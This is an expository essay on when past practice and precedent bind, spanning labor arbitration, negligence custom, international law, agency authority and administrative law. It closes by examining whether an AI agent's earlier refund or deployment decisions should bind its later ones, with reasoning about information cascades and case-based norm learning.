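Mittenthal also corrected an omission in his first paper, which had not addressed whose knowledge of a practice counts. The people who administer the collective agreement in a plant with 50 workers probably know what everyone does, but in a plant with 5,000, a department can have a practice that even its own union steward has never heard of. Mittenthal concluded that the agreement behind a practice must be as wide as the practice. Officials in one department can't bind the whole plant, and officials in one plant can't bind another. To give a practice effect across the plant, a union would have to show at least that plantwide representatives knew of it or should have known.

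Mittenthal applied this requirement only to practices that stand as separate conditions. When a practice clarifies ambiguous words or fills in general ones, he thought its existence was often enough. That distinction is sensible because an arbitrator has to give "day" some meaning, and choosing the one people already use does little harm, while a new obligation needs somebody's consent.

The arbitrator Howell Lankford writes in *The Two Sources of Past Practice* that people seldom quote the 1994 paper and should quote it more often. Anyone who relies on the 1961 paper alone will overestimate the force of practice, especially against clear contract language.

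### Enforcing a neglected rule again

An employer that has ignored a rule for years may want to enforce it again. In Mittenthal's example, a plant has always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes. More employees start coming in late, and management disciplines a few employees without warning. Management probably lacks just cause, because it had tolerated lateness for so long that everyone had a clear idea of what was acceptable. Once management tells employees that it will no longer ignore lateness, it can take reasonable disciplinary action.

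An employer that has tolerated lateness for years has to give notice before it enforces the rule again, but it doesn't need the union's agreement. A buyer who retracts a waiver in a sales contract is in a similar position. The toleration affects only whether the employer can fairly punish employees for being late. It doesn't give them a right to be late, just as lax enforcement of a rule against washing up early didn't create a right to wash-up time.

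Notice isn't always enough, however. In a case that Wallen reports, the agreement allowed 15 minutes for lunch, but for years employees had bought their food at a stand and then taken 15 minutes to eat it. When the company tried to count the time at the stand, the arbitrator held that the longer break had become a practice. The two situations may differ because a 15-minute lunch could reasonably start at the stand or at the table, and the practice had settled which, whereas a shift due to start at 8:00 couldn't reasonably be thought to start at 8:05.

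An employer can prevent a practice from forming by objecting early. The supervisors who tried to stop employees from washing up did this, even though their efforts mostly failed.

### Settlements that set no precedent

Employers and unions settle many grievances without an arbitrator, and those settlements can affect later disputes. Mittenthal quotes the arbitrator George Taylor, who thought the resulting understandings could be at least as durable as the contract's terms. In the steel industry, a grievance settlement could fix the size of a crew. An employer that expects a settlement to have lasting effects has a reason to fight even a small claim.

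The two sides can avoid such a fight by stating in the settlement that it sets no precedent and that neither may cite it in another case. Suppose six employees clean up after a solvent leak and claim pay for 15 extra minutes of washing. The company thinks it owes them nothing, but arbitration would cost far more than the claim, so it agrees to pay them under such a settlement. The settlement still binds the company to pay those six people. After the next leak, though, the union can't use it to prove that the company owes extra wash-up time, nor can the company use it to prove that 15 minutes is the accepted limit.

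The clause works like the "unpublished" label on an appeals court's opinion. Its drawback is that it leaves the underlying question open, so the same argument may recur after every leak, and employees with identical claims may get different answers.

The clause also covers only the settlement. If the company began to pay for extra washing after every leak without waiting for a grievance, the union could argue that these later payments had become a practice. To avoid that, an employer has to monitor its supervisors' conduct as well as the agreements it signs.

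### The duty to bargain before a change

Arbitrators apply the collective agreement, but the National Labor Relations Act separately requires US employers to bargain with their employees' union before changing the terms of employment. This duty applies even when no agreement is in force, for example during negotiations for a first contract. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, decides whether an employer has violated it. In these cases, the party relying on past practice is often the employer, which argues that it changed nothing because it did what it had always done.

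The main precedent is *NLRB v. Katz* (1962). During negotiations, an employer gave some workers merit raises without consulting the union, and defended the raises as part of its long-standing practice of regular merit reviews. The Supreme Court suggested that it might treat automatic raises differently, but these raises involved "a large measure of discretion", so the union had no way of knowing whether the employer had departed from its practice. In *Raytheon* (2017), the National Labor Relations Board gave employers more freedom by letting them make discretionary changes on their own if the changes were similar in kind and degree to earlier ones.

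The NLRB overruled that part of *Raytheon* in *Wendt Corporation and Shopmen's Local Union No. 576* (2023). Wendt had temporarily laid off ten employees in February 2018, while negotiating its first agreement with a new union. It pointed to earlier layoffs in 2001, 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2015, and argued that it had always laid people off when work ran short. The Board found that the earlier layoffs had not been regular and frequent enough to establish a practice.

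The outcome depends partly on how one describes the practice. Five layoffs in 17 years look sporadic, but a policy of laying people off whenever orders fall might account for all of them. Wendt's description still left open how many people the company would lay off, which ones and for how long, which is the kind of discretion that concerned the Court in *Katz*.

The Board also reaffirmed that an employer can't rely on changes it made before its employees had a union, when it had no duty to bargain. In *Tecnocap*, issued the same day, the Board held that a practice of making changes under a management-rights clause can't justify further changes after the agreement expires. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers’ Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) reports that one member agreed that Wendt had broken the law but would not have reconsidered *Raytheon*. His position was reasonable,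 because Wendt lost under the old test too.

The Board may soon overturn *Wendt*. In August 2026 its general counsel, who prosecutes these cases, announced that she intends to challenge both *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, argues that the two decisions delay labor contracts by forcing the parties to bargain over every issue, even where there is a long record of past action. She nevertheless told the agency's regional offices to keep applying existing Board law.

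By tradition, the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent, and Republicans gained a third seat on 7 August. Mondaq's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) predicts case-by-case reversals over the following 12 to 24 months. The first came on 23 September, according to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), but it concerned employee misconduct during union activity, not past practice. Precedents that the Board has yet to overrule remain binding, as Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) points out, so an employer that acts as if *Wendt* had been overruled risks losing a case under it.

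## When repeated conduct does not bind

The law may refuse to protect a dangerous or illegal practice even if a buyer knew about it and never objected despite having every chance to, or an arbitrator found it as clear and long-standing as Mittenthal required. Harmless conduct can also fail to bind, either because the people involved never thought of it as a rule or because the person who did it had no power to make one.

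### Careless practices

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, their last refuge before New York, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow later sank. Four other tugs on the same route had stopped at the breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all received radio reports of strengthening easterly winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but the sets belonged to the masters, and neither worked properly.

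In *The T.J. Hooper*, no statute required the two tugs to carry radio receivers, and the trial judge, Coxe (1931), relied on practice instead. One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe found their use so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice". He concluded that the owner should have supplied working radios and that both tugs were unseaworthy without them.

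On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, reached the same result for a different reason. As he read the evidence, only one company equipped its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews, so the *Hooper*'s owner could say that it had done what most owners did. Hand answered that common practice is usually prudent but can't be the legal standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave tugs with slow, heavy tows a warning they could get no other way.

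Lawyers cite the case for the rule that following a general custom is no defense, but the facts fit that rule imperfectly. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not. His broad statement about custom was therefore close to dicta. The two judges also described the same practice differently. Most tugs carried radios, but most owners didn't supply them, so a summary that included only one of those facts could support either side.

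A practice can also become careless gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to erode them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found some erosion, investigated it, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

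On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. The next day, a booster joint failed and all seven astronauts died.

By Vaughan's account, the people involved followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, which makes this kind of drift harder to notice than deliberate rule-breaking. The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but like fourteen deployments without an outage, they were only weak evidence that the risk was small.

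Departing from a rule can be reasonable. A software team might drop its second reviewer after finding that automated tests catch the same mistakes. But it would need to compare the risk with the reason for having two reviewers, not just with the last deployment that went well.

### Unlawful practices

An employer has no duty to continue an illegal practice, however long it has followed it. Under U.S. Coast Guard guidance on past practice, managers must stop an illegal practice immediately. They don't have to bargain with the union over whether to stop, but they must notify it and bargain over how the change will work and how it will affect employees. The practice can end before that bargaining is finished. If the practice is lawful, managers must bargain over the change itself.

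Suppose a base has let its mechanics drive government trucks home for ten years. Federal law generally forbids employees to commute in government vehicles but makes exceptions, including one for certain field work. The commander decides the field work exception doesn't cover the mechanics. He has to end the trips at once, but the union can still bargain over where the mechanics will keep their tools and how those on the early shift will get to work.

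The commander might be wrong about the law, since repairing boats at distant stations could well count as field work. According to the Coast Guard guidance, an agency that ends a practice it considers illegal without notifying the union is responsible for having ended it if the practice turns out to be legal. Even if the commander is right and the trips must stop, failing to notify the union and bargain over the effects can be an unfair labor practice. The mechanics may have arranged their lives around the trucks, and the base would still have to address the effects on them.

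### Habit without a sense of obligation

Governments do many things regularly without thinking that the law requires them. Skipping the usual welcoming ceremony for a visiting president, for example, would be rude but not illegal. Customary international law arises from what states do rather than from treaties, but a general practice becomes law only if states follow it because they believe it is a matter of legal right or obligation. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

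The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). West Germany's coast curves inward between those of Denmark and the Netherlands. Its two neighbors wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, which gives each point to the country with the nearest coast and would have left West Germany with a small share. West Germany hadn't ratified the 1958 treaty that contained this method, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law anyway. The Court considered about fifteen examples of states that had used it.

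The Court held that these examples didn't establish a custom. More than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon would, so they were presumably applying it. Nothing showed that the others had felt obliged to use equidistance, and they might have used it because it was convenient. The Court said that even habitual conduct doesn't create a custom without a belief that the law requires it.

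Requiring states to believe that a custom is already law creates a well-known difficulty, because the first states to follow a new custom would be wrong to believe it. Governments also seldom explain why they act as they do, so judges often infer the belief from the practice, and the separate requirement of belief can then add nothing. The court's approach in the North Sea case, which was to consider what else could explain the conduct, is still useful. For example, boundaries that states drew under a treaty are poor evidence of a custom that applies outside it.

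The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The first condition is similar to sales law's requirement of knowledge and an opportunity to object. The second is a helpful addition, since people often ignore a minor irregularity because it isn't worth an argument.

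A state that keeps objecting while a custom forms can stay outside it. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain argued that Norway couldn't claim the waters of a bay whose mouth was more than ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice found that no such general rule existed, and added that the rule wouldn't have applied to Norway because Norway had always opposed it. This classic statement of the persistent objector rule was therefore unnecessary to the result, much like Hand's remark about custom.

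Under the Commission's conclusions, the objector must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. A state that first objects after the custom has formed is too late. An objector also cannot exempt itself from the most basic rules, such as the ban on genocide. Within those limits, the doctrine prevents a majority from turning its habits into obligations for a state that has objected from the start.

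### Conduct that the principal never saw

Unlike a state in a dispute about custom, an employee or broker acts for somebody else, so the law must also determine whether that person, the principal, approved of the conduct. The main American rules are in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a guide for courts written by judges, lawyers and scholars. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces many of these rules.

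A human agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, when she acts, that the principal wants her to act that way. The belief must rest on the principal's manifestations to her, meaning words or conduct that convey what he wants. Authority also covers acts necessary or incidental to achieving his objectives. A mechanic whose employer tells him to repair the brakes needn't ask which wrench to use, but he isn't authorized to open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

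A principal can also manifest assent through silence. The Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) says that a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts indicates authority to perform similar acts in future. But a principal can acquiesce only in acts he knows about. The agent must also have reason to take the silence as approval, and has more reason to do so if the principal would normally have objected to something he disliked.

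Suppose the owner of a dental clinic tells her office manager that he may spend up to $1,000 on any one order. During the year he places eleven orders for $3,000 each with the same supplier. He pays the invoices himself from the clinic's account, and the owner never learns of the orders. In December he places a twelfth.

The manager has no actual authority for the twelfth order. The only relevant thing the owner conveyed to him was the $1,000 limit. Her silence about the other eleven orders conveyed nothing, because she didn't know there was anything to object to. The manager may have come to think of $3,000 as normal, but that belief came from his own conduct, not hers, and more orders she didn't know about wouldn't give him authority.

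If the owner had seen the first eleven orders on her monthly statements and said nothing, the manager could probably rely on her silence to place a similar twelfth order. But her silence would not authorize him to lease a $90,000 X-ray machine. He would also lose the authority to place orders as soon as he had notice that the owner had revoked it, or if circumstances changed so that he should realize she would no longer agree, such as if she told the staff that the clinic could barely pay its rent.

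The case is harder if the owner had promised in January to read every monthly statement and tell the manager if anything bothered her, and then never opened one. She still didn't know about the orders, but the test is what the manager could reasonably believe from what she had conveyed to him, and she had in effect told him to treat her silence as approval. A court could find that he had actual authority. She could reply that an exception to a clear limit should also be clear, and that an honest manager would have asked her about the first $3,000 order.

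This version shows why the principal's ignorance isn't always decisive. But an agent gains little by merely making its records available. If the manager had put the invoices in a shared folder without such a promise from the owner, he would have had no good reason to think she had read them. An AI agent that logs its one-reviewer deployments where a manager could find them is in much the same position.

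The rules are stricter if the manager has a conflict of interest. If he secretly owned the supplier, each order would breach his duty of loyalty unless the owner consented to it. To get valid consent, he would have to act in good faith and disclose every fact he should know would reasonably affect her judgment. Monthly statements that showed the prices but not who owned the supplier would not be enough.

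#### Approval afterwards and appearances to others

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act after the fact, which is called ratification. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming a prior act so that it takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that it is a unilateral expression of the principal's assent to be bound. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events.

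Suppose the owner discovers the twelve orders, studies the invoices and approves them all. She is bound by all twelve, but she hasn't approved a thirteenth. But if she says nothing about the future, the manager may reasonably start to think she no longer minds orders of this size. She can avoid that by telling him that she approves these orders but the limit is still $1,000. If he had falsely told her that each order cost $900, her approval wouldn't have been a ratification, because she wouldn't have known what she was approving.

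Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that the agent has authority, provided that the belief is traceable to the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) distinguishes it from actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable belief rather than the third party's. Suppose the owner had introduced the manager to the supplier as the person who buys the clinic's equipment, without mentioning a limit. The supplier could then hold her to the twelfth order, even though the manager had broken her instructions and she might have a claim against him.

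The manager can't create apparent authority by assuring the supplier that he may spend $3,000, because that belief would come from him and not from the owner. These are the likely results for the twelfth order:

| What the owner did | Did the manager have actual authority? | Is the owner bound to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the earlier orders and had no contact with the supplier | No | Probably not |
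| Never saw them, but introduced the manager as her buyer | No | Yes, by apparent authority |
| Saw them and said nothing | Probably | Probably |
| Promised to read the statements and object, but never read them | Possibly | Possibly |
| Learned of the twelfth order afterwards and knowingly approved it | Not when he placed it | Yes, by ratification |

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the owner dismisses the manager but doesn't tell the supplier, she may have to pay for an order he places the following week. His apparent authority ends only when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that he acts for her.

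### Changing position with an explanation

Past conduct can also constrain a decider without binding it. US administrative agencies may generally abandon their old policies, but they have to explain the change. This duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) concerned swearing on live television. For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took no action over a single expletive used only for emphasis. It abandoned this approach in 2004 after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, then applied the new policy to two earlier Fox broadcasts without imposing a penalty. A federal appeals court set the decision aside, in part because its precedents required an agency that changed course to explain why its original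 reasons no longer decided the matter and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one.

The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, so it can't depart from a policy silently or ignore a rule that is still in force. It must also give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to convince a court that they are better than the old ones. It must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The FCC met this test because it had openly disavowed its earlier rulings and given rational grounds for the change, including that broadcasters could now bleep out a word more easily.

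The Department of Labor failed the test in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had treated service advisors, who sell repairs and maintenance at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it issued a regulation that reversed this position with almost no explanation. The Supreme Court noted that dealers had negotiated and designed their pay plans around the old position. Because the Department hadn't explained the change well enough given this reliance, courts owed its new reading no deference under *Chevron*. Agencies must still explain such changes, even though *Chevron* has since been overruled.

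Reliance mattered even more in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department moved to end DACA, a program that gave some people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Participants had enrolled in degree courses, started careers and bought homes. The government replied that the program had never promised them any rights. The Supreme Court thought that this might reduce the weight of their reliance but that the department still had to consider it. The Court also refused to consider a later secretary's new reasons for the decision, because an agency has to defend its action on the grounds it gave when it acted.

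The department could have considered the participants' reliance and still ended the program. The main difference from a binding practice is that the participants could not insist that the program continue. The duty to explain therefore protects people mainly against careless or hidden changes, and it leaves a record of why the old policy ended. Critics might reasonably object that a determined agency can reach the same result by writing a better memo.

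Before a court asks an agency to explain a change of position, it has to find that the position changed. In the Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had misled them. The FDA's guidance hadn't required any particular kind of study, but the agency then rejected their applications on the ground that the scientific evidence was weak, partly because they hadn't shown that dessert, candy and fruit flavors had benefits over tobacco flavors.

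The justices unanimously found that the agency had not changed its position on these points. The guidance had never committed the agency to a minimum standard of evidence. It had stressed comparisons between products and the appeal of sweet flavors to young people, so the Court regarded the comparison with tobacco flavors as a "predictable outgrowth" of the guidance. This reasoning gives agencies considerable freedom, because vague guidance is hard to contradict. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the duty to explain applies when an agency departs from nonbinding guidance.

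The FDA had also told companies that their marketing plans for keeping the products away from minors would be "critical", but then didn't read them "for the sake of efficiency". It didn't ask the Supreme Court to review the lower court's finding that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because it had read very similar plans from other companies and still rejected their applications. The justices sent the question of whether the error was harmless back to the appeals court.

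The companies had also hoped that the FDA would focus on cartridge-based devices rather than theirs. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), the Court held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". A company that only counted on an agency not to enforce a rule is therefore in a weaker position than the car dealers, who had based their pay arrangements on the Department of Labor's stated view of the law.

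## Whether an agent's earlier decisions should bind it

Lamond's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a decision doesn't normally commit the person who made it to deciding the same way again. Its example is a company that orders stationery from one supplier in January and can order from another in June without having to explain why. People use their old decisions as shortcuts, and if they come to doubt one, they think the matter through again. Courts and many other institutions give their past decisions more weight.

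An AI agent can be in either position. It is like the company buying stationery when it chooses how to lay out its own notes. But when it decides thousands of refund claims, it does the work of an institution, and some of courts' reasons for following precedent may apply to it.

### Which justifications carry over

Suppose an online shop's policy lets its agent refund the shipping charge when a parcel is "significantly late". In March, the agent refunds Ana, whose parcel came four days late. In April, Ben's parcel also comes four days late. The policy doesn't say whether four days is significant, so the shop could reasonably have decided either way at first, but now that it has refunded Ana, it needs a reason to refuse Ben.

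Lamond gives a legal example of the same kind. When somebody innocently buys stolen goods, the buyer and the original owner both have a good claim, and legal systems differ about who keeps the goods. If the merits don't favor either answer, equal treatment is a reason to repeat whichever answer was given first.

The argument from equal treatment fails if the policy's wording is "more than five days", because Ana's refund was then a mistake and Ben has no claim to the same mistake. Equal treatment also has little to do with the fourteen single-reviewer deployments. A second review of the fifteenth may annoy the engineer behind it, but it is hardly unfair to her.

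People who rely on an agent's past decisions can have a claim if they had good reason to rely on them. Suppose the agent tells a retailer that four-day delays always qualify, and the retailer promises its own customers the same terms. If the shop then changes its answer without warning, the retailer has to cover the difference. Lamond points out that only legitimate expectations count, and that a past decision creates one only if there is an established practice of following past decisions or some independent reason to follow them. Even then, the institution can announce that it will stop, so the shop could give the retailer notice and apply a stricter standard from June.

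Other software may also depend on what the agent did before. If an accounting program expects every refund to carry a certain code, a new code could break it. The shop should warn the people who run the program, since they would have to repair the damage, even though the program itself has no claim to the old code.

An agent's own habit creates no such claim. An agent that has always used one reviewer hasn't signed a lease or turned down a job because of it, and it loses nothing by starting to use two. If it has written scripts around the old practice, replacing them may cost money, but the principal can weigh that like any other expense.

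Predictability matters to the people who oversee an agent. A manager who has read a month of refund decisions can guess how the agent will treat most of the next month's claims and spend her time on the unusual ones. But a growing memory can make an agent harder to predict, because its answer may depend on which few records the search returns. Unlike people who deal with courts, the manager can also write "four days is enough" into the policy, or run the agent on 500 invented claims before it sees a real one.

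Courts also follow precedent to save effort. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes experiments with agents that learn a group's norms by observation. It suggests a similar approach for artificial agents, which would follow learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones, because working out the ideal norm every time takes a lot of effort.

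For an agent that decides refunds, the slowest step is usually asking a person. Rereading the policy takes seconds, but an answer from the manager may take a day. Saving time is therefore a good reason to reuse her answer when the same question comes up again, but a poor reason for the agent to reuse its own guess.

### What ten agreeing records prove

Reusing a guess also makes the records look more convincing than they are. Suppose ten records all approve the same kind of claim. There are two possible answers, nothing favored either beforehand, and each decider is right 70% of the time. If all ten judged independently, each decision multiplies the odds in favor of approval by 7/3:

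$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}780$$

If ten deciders independently judged the claim and all approved it, the odds that approval is correct are about 4,780 to 1. If the first decider judged the claim and the other nine copied the result, the ten records contain only one judgment, and the odds are 7 to 3.

The two sets of records can look identical, but new evidence should affect confidence in their conclusions very differently. Suppose another reviewer, who is also right 70% of the time, examines the question independently and disagrees. The odds that the ten independent decisions are right fall to about 2,050 to 1, which is still overwhelming, while the odds for the copied ones fall to even.

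Copying can be sensible for each person who does it. Economists call the result an information cascade, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research on it. In a simple version, people decide one after another. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people approve, the third should approve even if her own evidence points the other way, because the evidence is two against one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position, as is everyone after that.

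The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again. About 16% of these sequences therefore settle on the wrong answer ($0.09/0.58 \approx 0.16$). That is lower than the 30% error rate of somebody who decides alone, but adding more people to the line doesn't reduce it further. A hundred people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong.

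The result is worse when evidence takes effort to obtain. The second person and everyone after them may then find it easier to copy the first, which leaves the error rate at 30%. If the copies are also inaccurate, for instance because a summary garbled the first decision, the followers can do worse than if each had decided alone. Agents seem prone to copying earlier decisions, since those in the experiments by Xu and colleagues almost stopped consulting the documentation after an earlier success.

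Appeals courts that face the same question one after another may also fall into a cascade. Written opinions should make this less common, because they give later judges the reasoning as well as the result, so a weak argument can be noticed. But busy judges may pay more attention to how earlier cases came out than to the details of the opinions. A mistaken line of cases can also last a long time, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree. Mistakes in an agent's memory can last for a similar reason if people check it only when something goes wrong, since fourteen uneventful deployments give nobody a reason to check.

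Copies of one model can agree for the wrong reason even if none of them reads the others' records, because they have the same training. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten copies share a single judgment on some question, and a 99% chance that they judge independently. When all ten agree, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{0.01(0.7) + 0.99(0.7^{10})}{0.01(0.3) + 0.99(0.3^{10})} \approx 12$$

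A 1% chance of a shared judgment reduces the odds from 4,780:1 to about 12:1, and a 10% chance reduces them to about 3:1.

### How agents differ from courts

In court, Ben's lawyer would look for cases like Ana's, and the shop's lawyer would look for differences between Ana's case and Ben's. When an agent decides Ben's claim by itself, nobody does either. A developer could ask a second model to argue the other side, although a copy of the same model may well overlook the same differences. For a large claim, it would be better to involve a person.

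Courts that set precedents usually publish their reasons, whereas an agent's log may contain only "refund approved". A developer can require the agent to record its reason when it decides, so that a later reader can see whether it gave the refund because of a delay or because the customer was loyal. The stated reason may not be what produced the decision, but people can still test it. If the same reason would also justify refunds the shop would never pay, it is a bad basis for later decisions.

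A litigant who loses can often appeal. The shop can offer something similar by sending disputed claims to an employee, whose decisions would then carry more authority than the agent's. But customers dispute refusals and seldom complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. If the employee saw only disputed claims, her corrections would mostly push the agent toward paying, so she would also need to check a random sample of undisputed decisions.

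Reopening a legal question takes lawyers months of work, but an agent can reconsider a claim with little effort. This weakens the case for sticking to old decisions, but it also lets customers resubmit a claim until the agent approves it. If the agent approves a doubtful claim 20% of the time, a customer who submits it ten times in slightly different words has about an 89% chance of at least one approval. The shop can prevent this by treating its first answer to a claim as final unless the customer offers new facts, much as courts do with finished cases. This doesn't mean the answer should also govern other customers' claims.

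Judges also disagree with each other far more than copies of a model do, and some explanations of precedent depend on that disagreement. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) argues that judges with different views would follow their own court's precedents, even when they think the result is wrong, because they can all gain from a compromise in which each accepts some unwelcome results in return for results they prefer in other cases. Copies of one model with the same instructions have little to gain from such a compromise, but the explanation might apply to agents that represent different departments or companies.

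Disagreement also helps the law improve in the model in *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006). A dog has bitten somebody, and the court must decide whether the owner should have used a leash. The right answer depends on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place was. The first judge considers only the dog and makes owners liable if their dogs are aggressive enough. A later judge has to accept that rule, but she can distinguish cases by location. The owner of a gentle dog might then be liable for a bite on a playground, and the owner of a fierce one might not be liable for a bite in a forest. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best rule based on the dog alone gets a quarter of cases wrong, and the best rule that also considers location gets an eighth wrong.

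Changing the law takes effort, so the judges in this model do it only when they strongly dislike the current rule. A court whose judges have different biases revises its rules more often, and on average the biases cancel out. Copies of one AI model would probably share a bias, so it wouldn't cancel out, and they would seldom object to a rule another copy had made. They could still improve the rule by adding a fact it left out. This result is theoretical, however, and in practice a new fact may be irrelevant or wrong.

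### Proposals to guide AI by decided cases

Some researchers want AI systems to learn norms from decided cases, because hand-written rules rarely cover enough situations and what a model has learned from data is hard to inspect. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, considers Horty's reason model a suitable way to combine hand-written rules with learning from data. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2025) trace the long history of programs that work with legally relevant factors back to HYPO, a system that could cite a precedent, distinguish it, or argue that a new case was even stronger.

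*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) proposes that a machine could build up its norms one decision at a time, as common law courts do. The decisions can come from different people, and nobody has to write a complete set of rules in advance. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of this project, which Canavotto shares with Horty and Eric Pacuit. Their proposed application is a robot that looks after children.

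Suppose a father lets his daughter stay up late on a school night because she has finished her homework. Under the reason model, the robot must then treat finished homework as outweighing a school night. If the same situation comes up on Thursday, she can stay up again. If she also has a fever, the earlier decision doesn't settle the matter, because the fever is a new factor against staying up. The robot can then ask a parent. The precedents here are the parents' decisions. If the robot had to guess on the first night, there would be no comparable reason to follow its guess later.

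Real decisions are often inconsistent, which Horty's original models don't allow for. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports a method for estimating how much each reason counts. The method is at least 95% accurate under reasonable conditions, and at least 80% accurate when the training data cover only a small share of the possible cases. It also tolerates noisy and even inconsistent data. But no set of weights can agree with two decisions that contradict each other, so such a method has to treat past decisions as evidence rather than as binding.

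The most detailed experiment, in *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), compared written guidelines with past cases as ways to help people and a language model match the judgments of particular groups. In one task, they decided whether to keep or remove comments from three communities on Reddit, a discussion site. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, aiming to match the ratings of people with certain experiences of toxic posts. Each task had one version with the guidelines and another with the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case.

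In the version with cases, the person or the model marked each past case as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common outcome among the chosen precedents became the decision, with ties going to the most similar case. This is how much more often the decisions matched the group's own when they came from cases instead of guidelines:

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 points | +32.9 points |
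| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 points | +23.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | no significant difference | +10.6 points (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 points | +23.6 points |
| Raters who had been targets | +19.1 points | +20.8 points |

Chen and Zhang also tested whether it mattered that the precedents were binding. After marking the cases, the human participants gave a final decision of their own, which could differ from the outcome of the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions from written guidelines. The result was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points. The reported tests compare binding precedents and free decisions with the guidelines but not with each other, so the advantage of binding precedents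 is less certain than it seems.

The human result for r/Coronavirus also calls for caution because it rests on a single batch of ten comments. The language model made 15 separate judgments about cases but only one about the guidelines, so some of its improvement may come from combining many answers. The model was gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is far behind current models, and a newer one might apply the guidelines better. Accuracy was erratic with only one or three cases, and it leveled off at different numbers of cases for different groups.

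The biggest limit on applying these results to agent memory is that the past cases were the moderators' or raters' own judgments, which the model was meant to reproduce. A majority vote among past cases makes sense if they are reasonably independent, but much less sense if an agent filled the store with its own decisions, because nine of ten votes may be copies of the first. Chen and Zhang's results and the experiment by Yao and colleagues together suggest that decided cases can guide a model well, but that the model will also follow bad ones.

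### Three degrees of force

Suppose the shop's policy still says "significantly late", but when the agent reads Ben's claim, its own assessment is that four days is too short. Ana's refund could have any of three degrees of force:

| Force of Ana's refund | What the agent does about Ben | What can end the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Pays him, unless his case differs in a relevant way | A decision by someone with power over the policy |
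| Binding unless the agent explains a departure | Pays him, or refuses and records why | A good reason, which the agent may supply |
| Evidence only | Considers Ana's refund along with everything else | A different assessment by the agent |

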